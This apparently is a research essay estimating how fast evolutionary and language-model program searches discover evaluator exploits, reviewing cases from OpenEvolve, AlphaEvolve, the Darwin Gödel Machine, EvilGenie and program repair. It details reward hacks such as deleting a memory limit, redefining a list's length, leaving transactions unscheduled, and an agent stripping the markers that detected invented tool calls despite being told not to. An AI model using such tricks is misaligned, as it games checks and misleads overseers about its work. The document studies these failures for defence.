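Suppose one in 1,000 of a search's edits produces an exploit. Somebody then allows new kinds of edit, and the search uses them for a share *s* of its attempts. The discovery rate becomes

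(1 − *s*) × (rate for old edits) + *s* × (rate for new edits)

Suppose a search finds an exploit once every 1,000 evaluations on average. If half its attempts now go to new edits that produce an exploit 1% of the time, the average wait falls to about 180 evaluations. If the new edits never produce one, the wait doubles to 2,000. The wait depends on how often attempts produce an exploit, not on how many exploits the space contains, so a new encoding could add many exploits and still slow the search if it also added enough useless candidates.

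If the old edits could never produce an exploit, new edits that make even a few exploits reachable turn an infinite wait into a finite one. Adding edits also dilutes the old ones, but this can lengthen the wait only by a limited factor. A search that still makes old edits in a tenth of its attempts will take at most ten times as long to find an exploit, although that may be longer than anyone runs it.

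The amount of dilution depends on how the search picks its edits. A search that mostly keeps to the old kinds of edit will hardly slow down, however large the space becomes.

### Distant moves and tiny robots

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. Most students entered conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network that gave its move as a pair of coordinates. According to Lehman and colleagues, its output units used an exponential function, so it could output moves extremely far away. When it did, its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and forfeited.

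A network that could choose only squares near the existing pieces would never have found this exploit. The exponential function probably also made distant moves common. Suppose the coordinate is *e*ˣ, where *x* is the signal reaching the output unit. Raising *x* from 3 to 12 changes the coordinate from 20 to about 160,000. An opponent that stored a square board of that width would need memory for 26 billion squares, which no student's computer had in 1997. If the coordinate were proportional to *x*, the signal would have to grow 8,000-fold to reach the same square. Both encodings can express the move, but far more of the likely edits produce it with the exponential one.

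In the second case, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that saved computing time by adjusting its time step to each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and used shorter steps for them. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator then pushed these cells back up, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

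Bodies this small can be a negligible part of a search space. Suppose a robot is a 5 × 5 × 5 grid in which each of the 125 positions is filled or empty at random. Fewer than one robot in 10²⁹ would have five cells or fewer, so random sampling would in practice never produce one. But an evolutionary search can remove cells a few at a time. If each removal lengthens the time step and raises the score a little, the search could reach a tiny body after perhaps a hundred successful edits. So how soon a search finds an exploit can depend very little on the exploit's share of the whole space, and much more on the share of likely edits that lead toward it.

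In response, Cheney's team restricted the search space by raising the minimum robot size. They also dealt with the fault in the simulator by increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing the time-step calculation.

### Scoped edits and whole-file rewrites

When a language model writes the candidates, the form of its edits affects which programs it is likely to produce. In a scoped edit, the model replaces a passage of the parent program, ideally inside a block the researcher has marked as editable. In a whole-file rewrite, it returns a new file that can differ from the parent anywhere.

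In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three program-evolution systems on ten problems in computer systems research. They report, with two examples, that whole-file rewrites "significantly" increased the frequency and subtlety of reward hacking compared with scoped edits.

The first comes from Prism, a task in which the program must assign language models to graphics processors without exceeding any processor's memory. When whole-file rewrites were allowed, the search produced a program that deleted the variable holding the memory limit. When the program later referred to the missing variable, it caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied.

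The second comes from Cloudcast, where the program plans how to copy data to several cloud regions cheaply. The model was supposed to improve only the function that finds paths, but a whole-file rewrite left some of the data unsent, which cut the cost by 90%. That saving should have looked suspicious, because the legitimate solution that Cheng and colleagues describe cut costs by 31% compared with sending the data separately to every destination.

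Cheng and colleagues give no counts to support "significantly". They don't say how many runs used each kind of edit, how many of those runs produced an exploit, or at which iteration. They also list reward hacking as a common failure, based on 420 search records classified by a language model, but they don't give the share of records with each failure. The claim is therefore an experienced team's observation, supported by two good examples rather than a measured difference in discovery rates.

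The team may already have the data for a better comparison. Their published settings for OpenEvolve turn whole-file rewrites off, so the Prism exploit presumably came from separate runs. But their settings for another system, ShinkaEvolve, make 60% of edits scoped and 30% full rewrites. They ran each system three times per task with each of two models, on ten tasks, for 100 iterations per run. For ShinkaEvolve that is about 6,000 candidates, including roughly 3,600 scoped edits and 1,800 rewrites. If the logs label the edits, and ShinkaEvolve's rewrites can change as much of the file as OpenEvolve's, someone could count how often each type turned a legitimate parent into an exploit.

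The Prism program suggests two reasons why rewrites might find exploits sooner. A rewrite can reach code outside the editable block, such as the memory limit, and it can make several changes at once. Deleting the limit would probably have crashed a program that had no code to catch the resulting error, and the search would have discarded that program. A rewrite could delete the limit and add the error handling together. With smaller edits, one edit would have to add the error handling first, when it had no effect on the score, and that code would have to survive until a later edit deleted the limit.

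Wider access can also waste effort. On Cloudcast, Cheng and colleagues found that when the prompt included the simulator's internal code, the model spent iterations adjusting irrelevant details. They recommend showing it little more than the function to improve and a few helper functions. The extra code dilutes the search for the intended solution, but it might also contain a quick route to an exploit, so including it could either speed up or slow down the discovery of exploits.

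Another of their tasks compared three scopes of editing. The candidates were teams of language-model agents that write software together, and the score was

1 / (1 + number of failures)

where the failures included mistakes in checking the work. The team widened the scope in stages:

| What the search could change | Success on programming tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting program) | 40% |
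| The agents' definitions and how they communicate | 47% |
| Also the flow of checking and communication, using GPT-5 | 53% |
| Also the number and types of agents | 30% |

At the widest scope, the search removed the agent that checked the work. This could raise the score by eliminating checking mistakes. For example, a team with four failures, two of them checking mistakes, would see its score rise from 1/5 to 1/3. But the resulting program succeeded less often on the actual programming tasks than the starting program did.

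This is a plausible example of extra reach, because the narrowest scope didn't let the search remove an agent. It is weak evidence about speed, because Cheng and colleagues report only one configuration at each of the three scopes, and only the widest produced an exploit. If all three had been equally likely to produce the only exploit, it would have come from the widest a third of the time.

Restricting edits still allows any exploit that fits inside the editable code. In a task about spreading work across processors, a program scored well by giving zero weight to 97% of the components it was supposed to place. Cheng and colleagues stopped this by making the evaluator require at least one copy of every component. They recommend first removing code that the search doesn't need from the file, then starting with scoped edits and moving to rewrites only when the search needs larger structural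 changes.

### Larger search spaces in program repair

Long and Rinard measured the effect of enlarging the search space of SPR and Prophet, the two repair programs whose wrong patches far outnumbered their correct ones. Both programs list the statements most likely to contain the bug, generate possible changes to them, and test those changes in ranked order. SPR ranks the changes with hand-written rules, and Prophet uses a model that learned from human patches.

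Long and Rinard enlarged the search space in three ways. They raised the number of statements the program could change from 100 to as many as 2,000. They allowed conditions such as "less than" and comparisons between two variables, where the standard version could only test whether something equalled a constant. They also let a short expression take the place of a single variable or constant. Combining these changes gave 16 search spaces for each defect.

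They ran both programs for up to 12 hours on each of the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one of the spaces. Thirteen of these were in PHP, which has a much larger test suite, so they analysed those separately. The table gives Prophet's results for the other 11 defects. A template is a candidate change that may have a condition not yet filled in.

| Search space | Templates per defect | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No passing patch | Wrong patches found | Correct patches found |
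| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 statements | 20,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2,476 | 5 |
| 200 statements (standard) | 46,000 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2,557 | 7 |
| 200, richer conditions | 46,000 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 10,962 | 6 |
| 2,000 statements | 524,000 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1,222 | 7 |
| 2,000, richer conditions and replacements | 574,000 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7,914 | 5 |

The largest space contained a correct patch for all 11 defects, compared with 6 for the standard one. But Prophet found a correct patch first for only 2 defects, down from 5, and a wrong patch first for 7, up from 4. This supports the claim that a more expressive space favours exploits over intended solutions, though the pattern doesn't hold at every size. Going from 100 to 200 statements gave Prophet one more correct result and no additional wrong ones.

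The kind of expressiveness matters too. Richer conditions more than quadrupled the number of wrong patches found, from 2,557 to 10,962, while the number of correct ones fell by one. Raising the limit to 2,000 statements more than halved the number of wrong patches and left the number of correct ones unchanged. In the first case the ratio of wrong to correct patches rose from about 365 to about 1,800, and in the second it fell to about 175. (With only five to seven correct patches in each row, these ratios are rough.)

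Even the quadrupling doesn't show that the first exploit came sooner, because a richer language for conditions can produce hundreds of versions of one exploit. SPR and Prophet first check whether some pattern of true and false outcomes would make a template pass the tests, then look for conditions that produce that pattern. If the tests only use values of *x* up to 3 or above 10, the conditions *x* > 5, *x* > 6 and *x* > 7 all produce the same pattern. Prophet found a passing patch for 9 out of 11 defects both with and without the richer language.

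The PHP results are better evidence about speed. With a limit of 100 statements, Prophet found a passing patch, correct or wrong, for 11 of the 13 defects within 12 hours. With 200 or 300 it found one for all 13, and with 2,000 for only 9. SPR found one for 11, 12, 12 and 7 defects at the same four limits. Raising the limit helped at first, but then the search ran out of time among the extra candidates. Most of the first patches to pass in these runs were correct, so the slowdown applies to passing patches in general. The number of PHP defects for which Prophet found a wrong patch first barely changed, from 3 at the standard size to 2 at the largest statement limit.

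In PHP, the order of the search also affected dilution. Going from 200 to 2,000 statements increased the number of templates about twelvefold, but the same 13 defects had correct patches in both spaces. On average, the first correct template in the larger space was about eleven times further down the list under SPR's rules, which is almost the full dilution, but only six times further down under Prophet's learned ranking.

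A wrong patch can also be easier to find because it can be made in more places. A correct patch often has to change one particular statement. For one of the defects that only the larger spaces could fix, that statement ranked 1,926th on the list of suspicious statements. A wrong patch may pass the same tests by changing any of several statements, some of them ranked much higher.

These results don't transfer directly to evolution. SPR and Prophet work through a ranked list, so they can't build an exploit over several rewarded steps. Their searches were also limited by time (12 hours) rather than by number of evaluations. They can reject a patch after one failed test but must run the whole suite on a passing patch, so they get through fewer candidates per hour in a space full of exploits. Long and Rinard also left out the 45 defects for which none of the spaces contained a correct patch. Any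 passing patch for those defects would have been wrong, so including them would have made exploits look even more common.

### Limits that the software doesn't enforce

A limit on edits shrinks the search space only if the software enforces it. OpenEvolve lets researchers put markers around the editable part of a program. But Poudel and colleagues found that in version 0.5.1, the routine that applies scoped edits didn't check whether they fell between the markers, so their long run could change locked code. The default prompt also didn't tell the language model that any code was off limits. The researchers believed the framework was enforcing the limit until the search broke it.

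This complicates the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, who write that scoped edits would have protected Prism's memory limit because it can sit outside the editable block. They also used OpenEvolve, but don't give the version. If their version had the same gap, scoped edits could also have deleted the limit, though with a lower probability than rewrites.

An unenforced limit can look effective for a long time. Suppose 1 edit in 100 strays outside the markers and 1 in 20 of those creates an exploit, so that each edit has a 1 in 2,000 chance of creating one. About 5% of runs with 100 iterations would find an exploit, compared with 53% of runs with 1,500 iterations. A researcher who tried a few short runs would probably conclude that the markers worked.

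Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers, along with a sentence in the prompt explaining the rule. The prompt sentence might make forbidden edits rarer, but only the rejection would block them all. A framework could get the same protection by pasting only the editable block from each candidate into a clean copy of the original file before scoring it, which would also work for whole-file rewrites.

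Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes the code around the editable block as "immutable boilerplate", but its *Reward hacking prevention* page advises users to verify that this code hasn't changed. The advice may only be a precaution, and it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve allows changes to that code.

Even a strictly enforced limit on which text the search can edit doesn't limit what the program does when it runs. The GenProg candidate that deleted its target files didn't need to edit the tests. In Python, code inside the editable block can replace functions elsewhere in the program at runtime. Google Cloud recommends rejecting candidates that use features that make such interference easier, such as `exec` and `setattr`, and keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. Hiding the file makes a targeted exploit less likely, but a candidate that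 shares memory or files with the scorer could still interfere with it by accident. Running each candidate in a separate process, without permission to change the scorer's files, would remove those exploits from the search space.

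## Does the pace change when a language model writes the mutations?

A language model probably finds exploits that need several coordinated changes faster than random edits do, because it can make all the changes in one edit. For exploits that need only a small deletion, random edits might be almost as quick. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same evaluator. The evidence comes from systems that always used a model, and few of the reports give any timing.

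### What the model sees

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system, Evolution through Large Models, that used models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". The user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, provides a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function. A language model edits the program, and AlphaEvolve scores and stores the result. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model sees high-scoring programs as examples when it writes the next ones. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, uses a similar loop. The default prompt that Poudel and colleagues examined contains the instruction to "suggest improvements to the program".

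Some systems give the model more information. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that evolve by rewriting their own code. A parent agent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to make a child. The system keeps every child that can still edit code, and favours parents that score well and have few children.

Edits written by a language model are only partly blind. The model writes each edit before the evaluator scores it, but it uses information from its training about how programs usually work and which bugs are common, along with the instructions in its prompt. It may also have information about the evaluator. Using a language model changes the chance that an edit turns a given parent into an exploit, and could raise or lower it.

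### Exploits that random edits would miss

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports one AlphaEvolve user's account of a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. The evaluator presumably called Python's length function on the answer and got a false length.

A minimal version of this trick takes about 45 characters of Python. The chance of typing a particular 45 characters at random is about 1 in 10⁸⁹, and even if a trillion spellings worked equally well, it would be only 1 in 10⁷⁷. Selection wouldn't help much, because a half-written class usually stops the program from running. GenProg, which copies code from elsewhere in the same program, couldn't build the class unless the pieces were already there. A language model could write it directly, because it is only a few lines of ordinary Python.

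The cache exploit that Poudel and colleagues found is much easier to reach, because it only requires deleting `[-k:]`. Suppose the program has 3,000 characters and each random edit deletes one to ten consecutive characters. At least two of the roughly 30,000 possible edits would keep the whole cache, since deleting just `-k` leaves `[:]`, which also returns everything. The average wait would be at most about 15,000 evaluations, compared with a rough estimate of 720 from the four logged runs with a language model.

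But a random search could edit expressions instead of characters. Replacing a random expression with one of its own parts always leaves valid code. If the program allowed 1,000 such replacements and one of them removed the cut, the average wait would be 1,000 evaluations. The estimate of 720 is too uncertain to distinguish from 1,000. Much of the model's apparent advantage on this exploit could therefore come from writing code that runs, which a well-designed random editor can also do.

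### Honest attempts and small edits

A language model may also be much better at finding the intended solution. In the earlier race example, random edits found an exploit at a rate of 1/2,000 and a genuine solution at 1/50,000, so the exploit came first in 96% of runs. If a model finds them at 1/500 and 1/50, the average wait for an exploit is a quarter as long, but the exploit comes first in only 9% of runs. The model therefore makes exploits rarer if the researcher stops at the first high-scoring program, but if the search continues and the exploit scores higher than the genuine solution, it can still take over later, as it did in the long cache run.

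The model may also stay close to the starting program and so miss distant exploits. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved harnesses, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, and compared the code of 137 versions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average distance was 0.345 between two versions, but only 0.014 between a version and its nearest neighbour. Counting versions linked by distances of 0.05 or less as the same design left nine designs. Some of this closeness arises because the versions include the intermediate steps of multi-part edits.

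Small edits don't necessarily delay exploits, though. Among the versions that Yu and colleagues scored, how much two programs differed had almost no correlation with how much their scores differed. Random mutations are usually small too, so small edits don't clearly distinguish a language model from blind search.

The prompt also affects how unusual the model's mutations are. Kramár and colleagues' prompt asked for "a crazy idea", and they suspect this is why the best programs late in the run contained strange comments about things like "Holographic Attention". Such a prompt might help the search find unusual exploits sooner, but it could also waste evaluations on nonsense.

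### Exploits the model already knows

Language models can find some exploits without any evolution. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat by hard-coding the test answers or editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both explicitly cheated. A search that uses such a model could find its first exploit within a few candidates, even without help from selection.

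The choice of model can also matter a lot. In the circle-packing runs by Ishibashi and colleagues, the reviewer rejected none of the weaker model's roughly 200 candidates. By the rule of three, that model's exploit rate was probably below 1.5%, compared with 7.8% for the stronger model.

This is the closest to a controlled comparison of two mutation writers, because both had the same task and scorer. But each model had only two runs, and candidates within a run aren't independent, since one early idea can influence many later programs. The weaker model was also the reviewer, and it may have been bad at recognising its own exploits.

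### What AlphaEvolve's users met

In the *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* study, 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The study doesn't report how many experiments produced exploits, but one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

These exploits occurred even though another AI agent had checked each experiment's setup beforehand for patterns that the AlphaEvolve team knew could lead to exploits. Without that check, exploits would presumably have been more common and the first would have come sooner.

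The participants' own observations would give only rough timings, because they looked at a run several times on the first day and then about once a day or less. If a run produces 30,000 programs in three days, a daily check can date an exploit only to within 10,000 evaluations. But the researchers logged every experiment's evaluator and its full tree of candidates. Someone could search those records for the first program that redefines a list's length, and count the runs that never produced one.

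Kramár and colleagues had similar trouble when they used AlphaEvolve for safety research on Gemini, Google's language model. In early runs, they had it improve a prompt for generating jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. Some of the resulting jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. They fixed this by counting missing responses as failures. They say that surprising failures like this were common, but they don't say how many candidates it took to produce one.

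A search with random edits could plausibly have found this exploit. Random edits can easily make text longer, and if longer jailbreaks crash the servers more often, selection would favor each increase in length, much as it favored taller bodies in Sims's creatures.

Kramár and colleagues' main search was for better probes, small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found real improvements, but the researchers believe a large early gain came partly from luck. A probe's score depends on the random numbers used in training, so a design can score well without being better.

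False gains from random scoring errors arrive quickly. If 100 equally good designs have normally distributed random errors in their scores, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With 2,500 designs, it will be about 3.5 above. Most of the false improvement over 2,500 evaluations therefore comes in the first 100, whether a language model or a random number generator writes the designs. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by training each design several times.

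### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

Zhang and colleagues describe one exploit in enough detail to estimate when it appeared. They wanted to stop coding agents from reporting tool use that never happened. When its input was very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result without running anything. In one case it reported that tests had passed when it hadn't run them.

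To detect invented tool calls, the agent's code added markers to the record whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 points, averaged over three programming tasks. They earned the first point for avoiding invented tool calls and the second for using real tools throughout.

The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without exploiting the evaluator. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

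The system normally makes one new agent per iteration, and the starting agent is number 0. If the numbers follow the order of creation, the exploit appeared after about 114 new agents. When Zhang and colleagues say that agent 114 reached its score "quickly", they mean that it is only two modifications away from the starting agent. An exploit can be that close to the starting program and still take more than a hundred evaluations to find, because most of those evaluations test other edits.

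If this was the run's first exploit and the discovery rate was constant, the best estimate of the average wait is 114 evaluations. With only one exploit, the 95% interval runs from about 31 to 4,500 evaluations. The real uncertainty is larger, since Zhang and colleagues may have described this run partly because it produced an exploit.

The agent may not have worked out how to beat the check. The scoring functions were hidden from it, and the edit looks like ordinary tidying, with a comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers". A random edit could also delete the lines that wrote the markers, which would probably have defeated at least the first part of the check. Zhang and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent when the agent could see the scoring functions, though they don't report the two rates. This suggests that an agent finds exploits sooner when it can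 use information about the evaluator.

Yu and colleagues later ran the same system on secure coding, using 30 tasks to guide the search. The share of secure solutions on those tasks rose from 56.7% to 76.7%, a gain of about six tasks. On two sets of 30 new tasks, the share was no higher than before evolution. We can't tell from the pass rates alone why the gain didn't carry over. The agents may have exploited the original tasks, for example by storing answers, or they may have learned legitimate fixes that suited only those tasks. The search may also have picked an agent that did well on them by chance.

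### Evolution compared with reinforcement learning

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared evolution with reinforcement learning at finding loopholes in written rules. They built 72 simulated settings, with rules on matters such as airline tickets and drug patents. A language model wrote plans in plain English, and a second model simulated the consequences and scored them. The prompt asked for a high score and didn't mention loopholes.

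The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, kept a population of plans. It picked two parents, favouring high scorers, and had the model combine them and alter the result. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model itself after each batch of plans. Both methods could try 60 plans per setting. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited.

| Type of rules | EvoPrompt | Reinforcement learning |
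| --- | --- | --- |
| Real rules, with later fixes removed (32 settings) | 53.4% | 61.3% |
| Invented rules in realistic settings (20) | 52.4% | 52.0% |
| The same invented rules in fictional worlds (20) | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did better than EvoPrompt on the real rules, about the same on the realistic invented ones, and worse on the fictional ones. EvoPrompt's advantage over no search was also unclear, since independent samples from the same model reached 53.8% on the real rules.

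These percentages measure how many loopholes each method found, not how soon it found the first. The closest measure of speed is the recall of the first strategy on each method's list of discoveries, which was 43.4% for EvoPrompt and 44.4% for reinforcement learning on the real rules. So reinforcement learning gained most of its lead later. The lists give the order of discovery but not how many plans each method tried before its first entry.

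Liu and colleagues tracked the time to the first loophole in a separate experiment, but only with reinforcement learning. Larger penalties for bad outcomes delayed the first discovery but barely changed total recall. This fits the idea that a stricter score can slow discovery without preventing it.

The equal budgets are measured in plans, so they leave out the extra computing power that reinforcement learning needs to update the model. EvoPrompt's plans were also less realistic. On the real rules, a language model rated their feasibility at 1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to invented details, so some of the high-scoring plans may have worked only in the simulator.

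They also asked the model directly to "hack this system and find a loophole". It often refused, and they used this test only to measure refusals, so there is no recall figure to compare with the other methods.

### A race against random edits

Both of these methods start with a model that can already write a sensible plan, so comparing them doesn't show how a blind search would do. The same limit applies to the program-evolution cases. An exploit written by a language model proves that the evaluator has a gap that a program can exploit, but not that random edits would find it in any practical time. It seems plausible that they would find the deleted characters and the missing markers, and very unlikely that they would find the redefined list.

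A direct test would give a language model and a random editor the same starting program, evaluator and selection rule. Researchers would plant a loophole in the evaluator and log its use. A third search could use the model without the task description and with meaningless variable names. If this search found the loophole nearly as fast as the fully informed model, knowledge of the task would matter less than the ability to write working code.

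The test might not need many runs. If the discovery rates are constant, about four exploits from each search would usually be enough to detect a tenfold difference in speed. Detecting a twofold difference would take more than 30 from each.

Researchers should report how long a search takes as well as how many evaluations it uses, because a language model may write edits much more slowly than a random editor. If the model takes a minute per edit, the random editor takes almost no time, and scoring takes a second, the model has to find the exploit in about a sixtieth as many evaluations to finish at the same time.

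## Do larger and more varied populations find exploits sooner?

A larger population usually finds its first exploit in fewer generations, mainly because each generation contains more evaluations. Running several copies of a search in parallel saves time in the same way. Greater variety among the candidates, however, can change how many evaluations the search needs. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time and recorded when the first exploit appeared. In their parameter sweep, for example, Poudel and colleagues raised the number of islands and the population limit together, with one run per setting.

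### More evaluations at once

Suppose each evaluation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an exploit, whatever else is in the population.

| Search | Generations before the first exploit | Evaluations, adding up all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run, 100 candidates per generation | about 100 | 10,000 |
| One run, 1,000 candidates per generation | about 10 | 10,000 |
| Ten runs side by side, 100 candidates each | about 10 | 10,000 |

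With enough computers, the second and third searches take a tenth as long as the first, but they need just as many evaluations. Ishibashi and colleagues found that a run took 20 hours when four agents wrote programs in parallel, instead of an estimated 70. At that pace, an exploit in the 13th candidate would appear after about 45 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

Separate runs are less efficient when an exploit takes several rewarded steps, because no run can build on another's steps. In the earlier three-step example, a single run needs about 3,000 evaluations. With ten runs in parallel, the quickest finishes after about 970 evaluations, which takes about a third of the time, but the ten runs together use about 9,700.

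But separate runs can save evaluations if some of them get stuck. If half of all runs settle early on a design that can't lead to an exploit, a single run has a 50% chance of never finding one, however long it continues. The chance that ten runs all get stuck is about 1 in 1,000.

Luck affects a single run more on some tasks than on others. For *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), researchers ran jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, ten more times on each of 27 bugs for which it had already found a patch that passed the tests. It found a passing patch in all ten runs for 18 bugs, in at least seven for another 6, and in fewer than half for the other 3. They didn't repeat the runs on the 197 bugs without a patch, which could have taken 5,910 hours, so nobody knows how many of those it would have patched with more runs.

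### More variety for the same number of evaluations

In the earlier example where one kind of parent in a hundred was close to an exploit, variety didn't change the average discovery rate. Variety can still shorten the average wait a lot, because runs stuck on the wrong kind of parent may take extremely long to find an exploit, and those long waits make up most of the average.

A more varied population can find exploits in fewer evaluations because it keeps poor candidates alive. For example, an exploit might need two changes, each with a probability of 1/1,000 per edit, where the first change lowers the score on its own. If selection always discards candidates with only the first change, both changes have to happen in one edit, which takes a million evaluations on average. If such a candidate survives long enough to have 20 offspring, it has about a 2% chance of producing the exploit. These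 candidates appear about once every 1,000 evaluations, so the average wait falls to about 50,000 evaluations.

Keeping poor candidates can also slow the search. Ishibashi and colleagues set their search to take 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs. If only the top-scoring programs can lead to the exploit, the search wastes 30% of its evaluations and takes about 43% longer to find the exploit than if every parent came from the top 20%.

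*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews proofs that variety can prevent premature convergence, where the population settles too early on one kind of candidate, and can make recombining parents more effective. These proofs are about reaching high scores, so they could apply to an exploit or to the intended solution. Variety might speed up both without changing which comes first.

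Dividing a population into islands doesn't guarantee variety. In several early runs of MadEvolve, a system in which a language model evolves algorithms for cosmology, every island converged on nearly the same program. *MadEvolve* (2026) reports that preliminary runs of 30 to 50 generations were long enough to reveal the problem. The researchers also encountered reward hacking, but they don't say whether an exploit caused the convergence, and a legitimate program with a high score could also have caused it.

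### How an exploit takes over

Once an exploit scores far above everything else, selection copies it and the population loses variety. The loss of variety makes the intended solution less likely to appear and can delay a second, different exploit. It can't delay the first exploit, because the search has already found it.

The settings Ishibashi and colleagues used show how fast this can happen when no reviewer removes exploits. Each of their five islands held at most five programs, and the search took 70% of parents from the top-scoring fifth, which on a full island would be a single program. An exploit that became the best program on a full island would immediately be the parent of about 70% of that island's new candidates.

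After every 50 candidates, the search copied the best program from each island to its neighbours in a ring. An exploit could reach all five islands within 100 candidates of its discovery if the copies went both ways, or would take up to 200 if they went only one way. Most runs with the stronger model produced between 300 and 750 candidates, so an early exploit could affect most of the run.

Selection also spread one exploit through the top 69 distinct programs in the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined. The run had 200 iterations, so counting each program as a separate discovery would suggest that the search found an exploit about every three evaluations. Counting distinct programs would also overstate their variety, because they all got high scores in the same way.

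### Six hundred runs

Oved and colleagues compared three search strategies on five tasks. OpenEvolve keeps islands and an archive of programs, EvoX also evolves its own rule for selecting parents, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it goes. Each strategy ran on each task with 40 random seeds, for 200 iterations per run. The 600 runs produced 120,000 candidates, all written by the model gpt-5-mini. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

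The program that placed only 3 of 300 transactions, one from each of the task's three workloads, came from AdaEvolve. It scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent samples. The evaluator checked that a schedule didn't repeat a transaction, but not that it included all of them. Leaving some out shortened the schedule, which raised its score. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that placed all 300 transactions, AdaEvolve's advantage fell to 1.02 times, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because the best programs from its 40 runs were all valid.

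An earlier paper by the same team, *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail about what appear to be the same runs. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs used the extreme exploit. OpenEvolve's best program used a subtler one, leaving out about 45 transactions from one workload. The later paper counts three affected runs across all three strategies, so the third was presumably OpenEvolve's.

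These counts don't show that the strategies find exploits at different rates. If all 120 runs were equally likely to contain one of the three exploits, EvoX would escape all three about 29% of the time. The differences between tasks are clearer:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program was an exploit | Mean wait, if the rate is constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | 990 iterations |
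| Cloudcast | Sending no data, or misstating the price | 4 of 113 | 5,500 |
| Transaction scheduling | Leaving out transactions | 3 of 120 | 7,900 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 | over 8,000 |
| Heilbronn triangles | No exploit found | 0 of 120 | over 8,000 |

(The Cloudcast figure assumes that the two kinds of exploit occurred in different runs. The waits may be too long, because the counts leave out runs in which an exploit appeared but something else scored higher.)

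The 95% interval for PRISM runs from about 650 to 1,600 iterations, and the one for transaction scheduling from about 2,700 to 38,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The last two tasks are geometry problems, and their evaluators check that the program's output is valid.

More runs made finding an exploit much more likely. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exploited the evaluator, so a single run would have had a 5% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one exploiting run would have been about 15% with three runs and 44% with ten. The exploit also raised AdaEvolve's average score for a single run to 4,766, which ranked first, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. Without the two exploiting runs, its average would have been about 3,900, the lowest of the three.

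The researchers repeated the experiment with another model, gemini-2.5-flash, and found no transaction-scheduling exploit among the 118 winning programs they checked. The models may really differ, but the original runs produced only three exploits, so the result could easily be luck.

### What "found early and cheaply" implies

Neither paper gives the iteration at which AdaEvolve found its exploit. Oved and colleagues say the exploit was "found early and cheaply", and that this is why the 5.06 ratio didn't change when they compared the methods at equal numbers of tokens instead of candidates. Their other figures narrow down when it was found.

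The comparison is limited to about 38 million tokens, the total used by the 8,000 independent samples for this task. Divided among 40 runs of AdaEvolve, that is enough for about 30 candidates per run, or slightly more, since early candidates use fewer tokens. AdaEvolve could get its full score within that limit only if at least one run had found the exploit.

The earlier paper supports similar timing. It calculates the best way to divide a fixed number of candidates among runs. With about 800 candidates, the best choice for AdaEvolve on this task was 19 runs of 40 iterations, which would include at least one of the two exploiting runs 73% of the time. If either run had found the exploit by iteration 22, using 36 runs of 22 iterations would have included it at least 90% of the time and scored higher. With ten times as many candidates, the best length was still 40 iterations. So the first exploit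 probably appeared between iterations 23 and 40, and the second probably did too.

But the other 38 runs went 200 iterations without finding the exploit. Counting those runs, AdaEvolve found it about once every 3,800 candidates, with a 95% interval from roughly 1,100 to 32,000.

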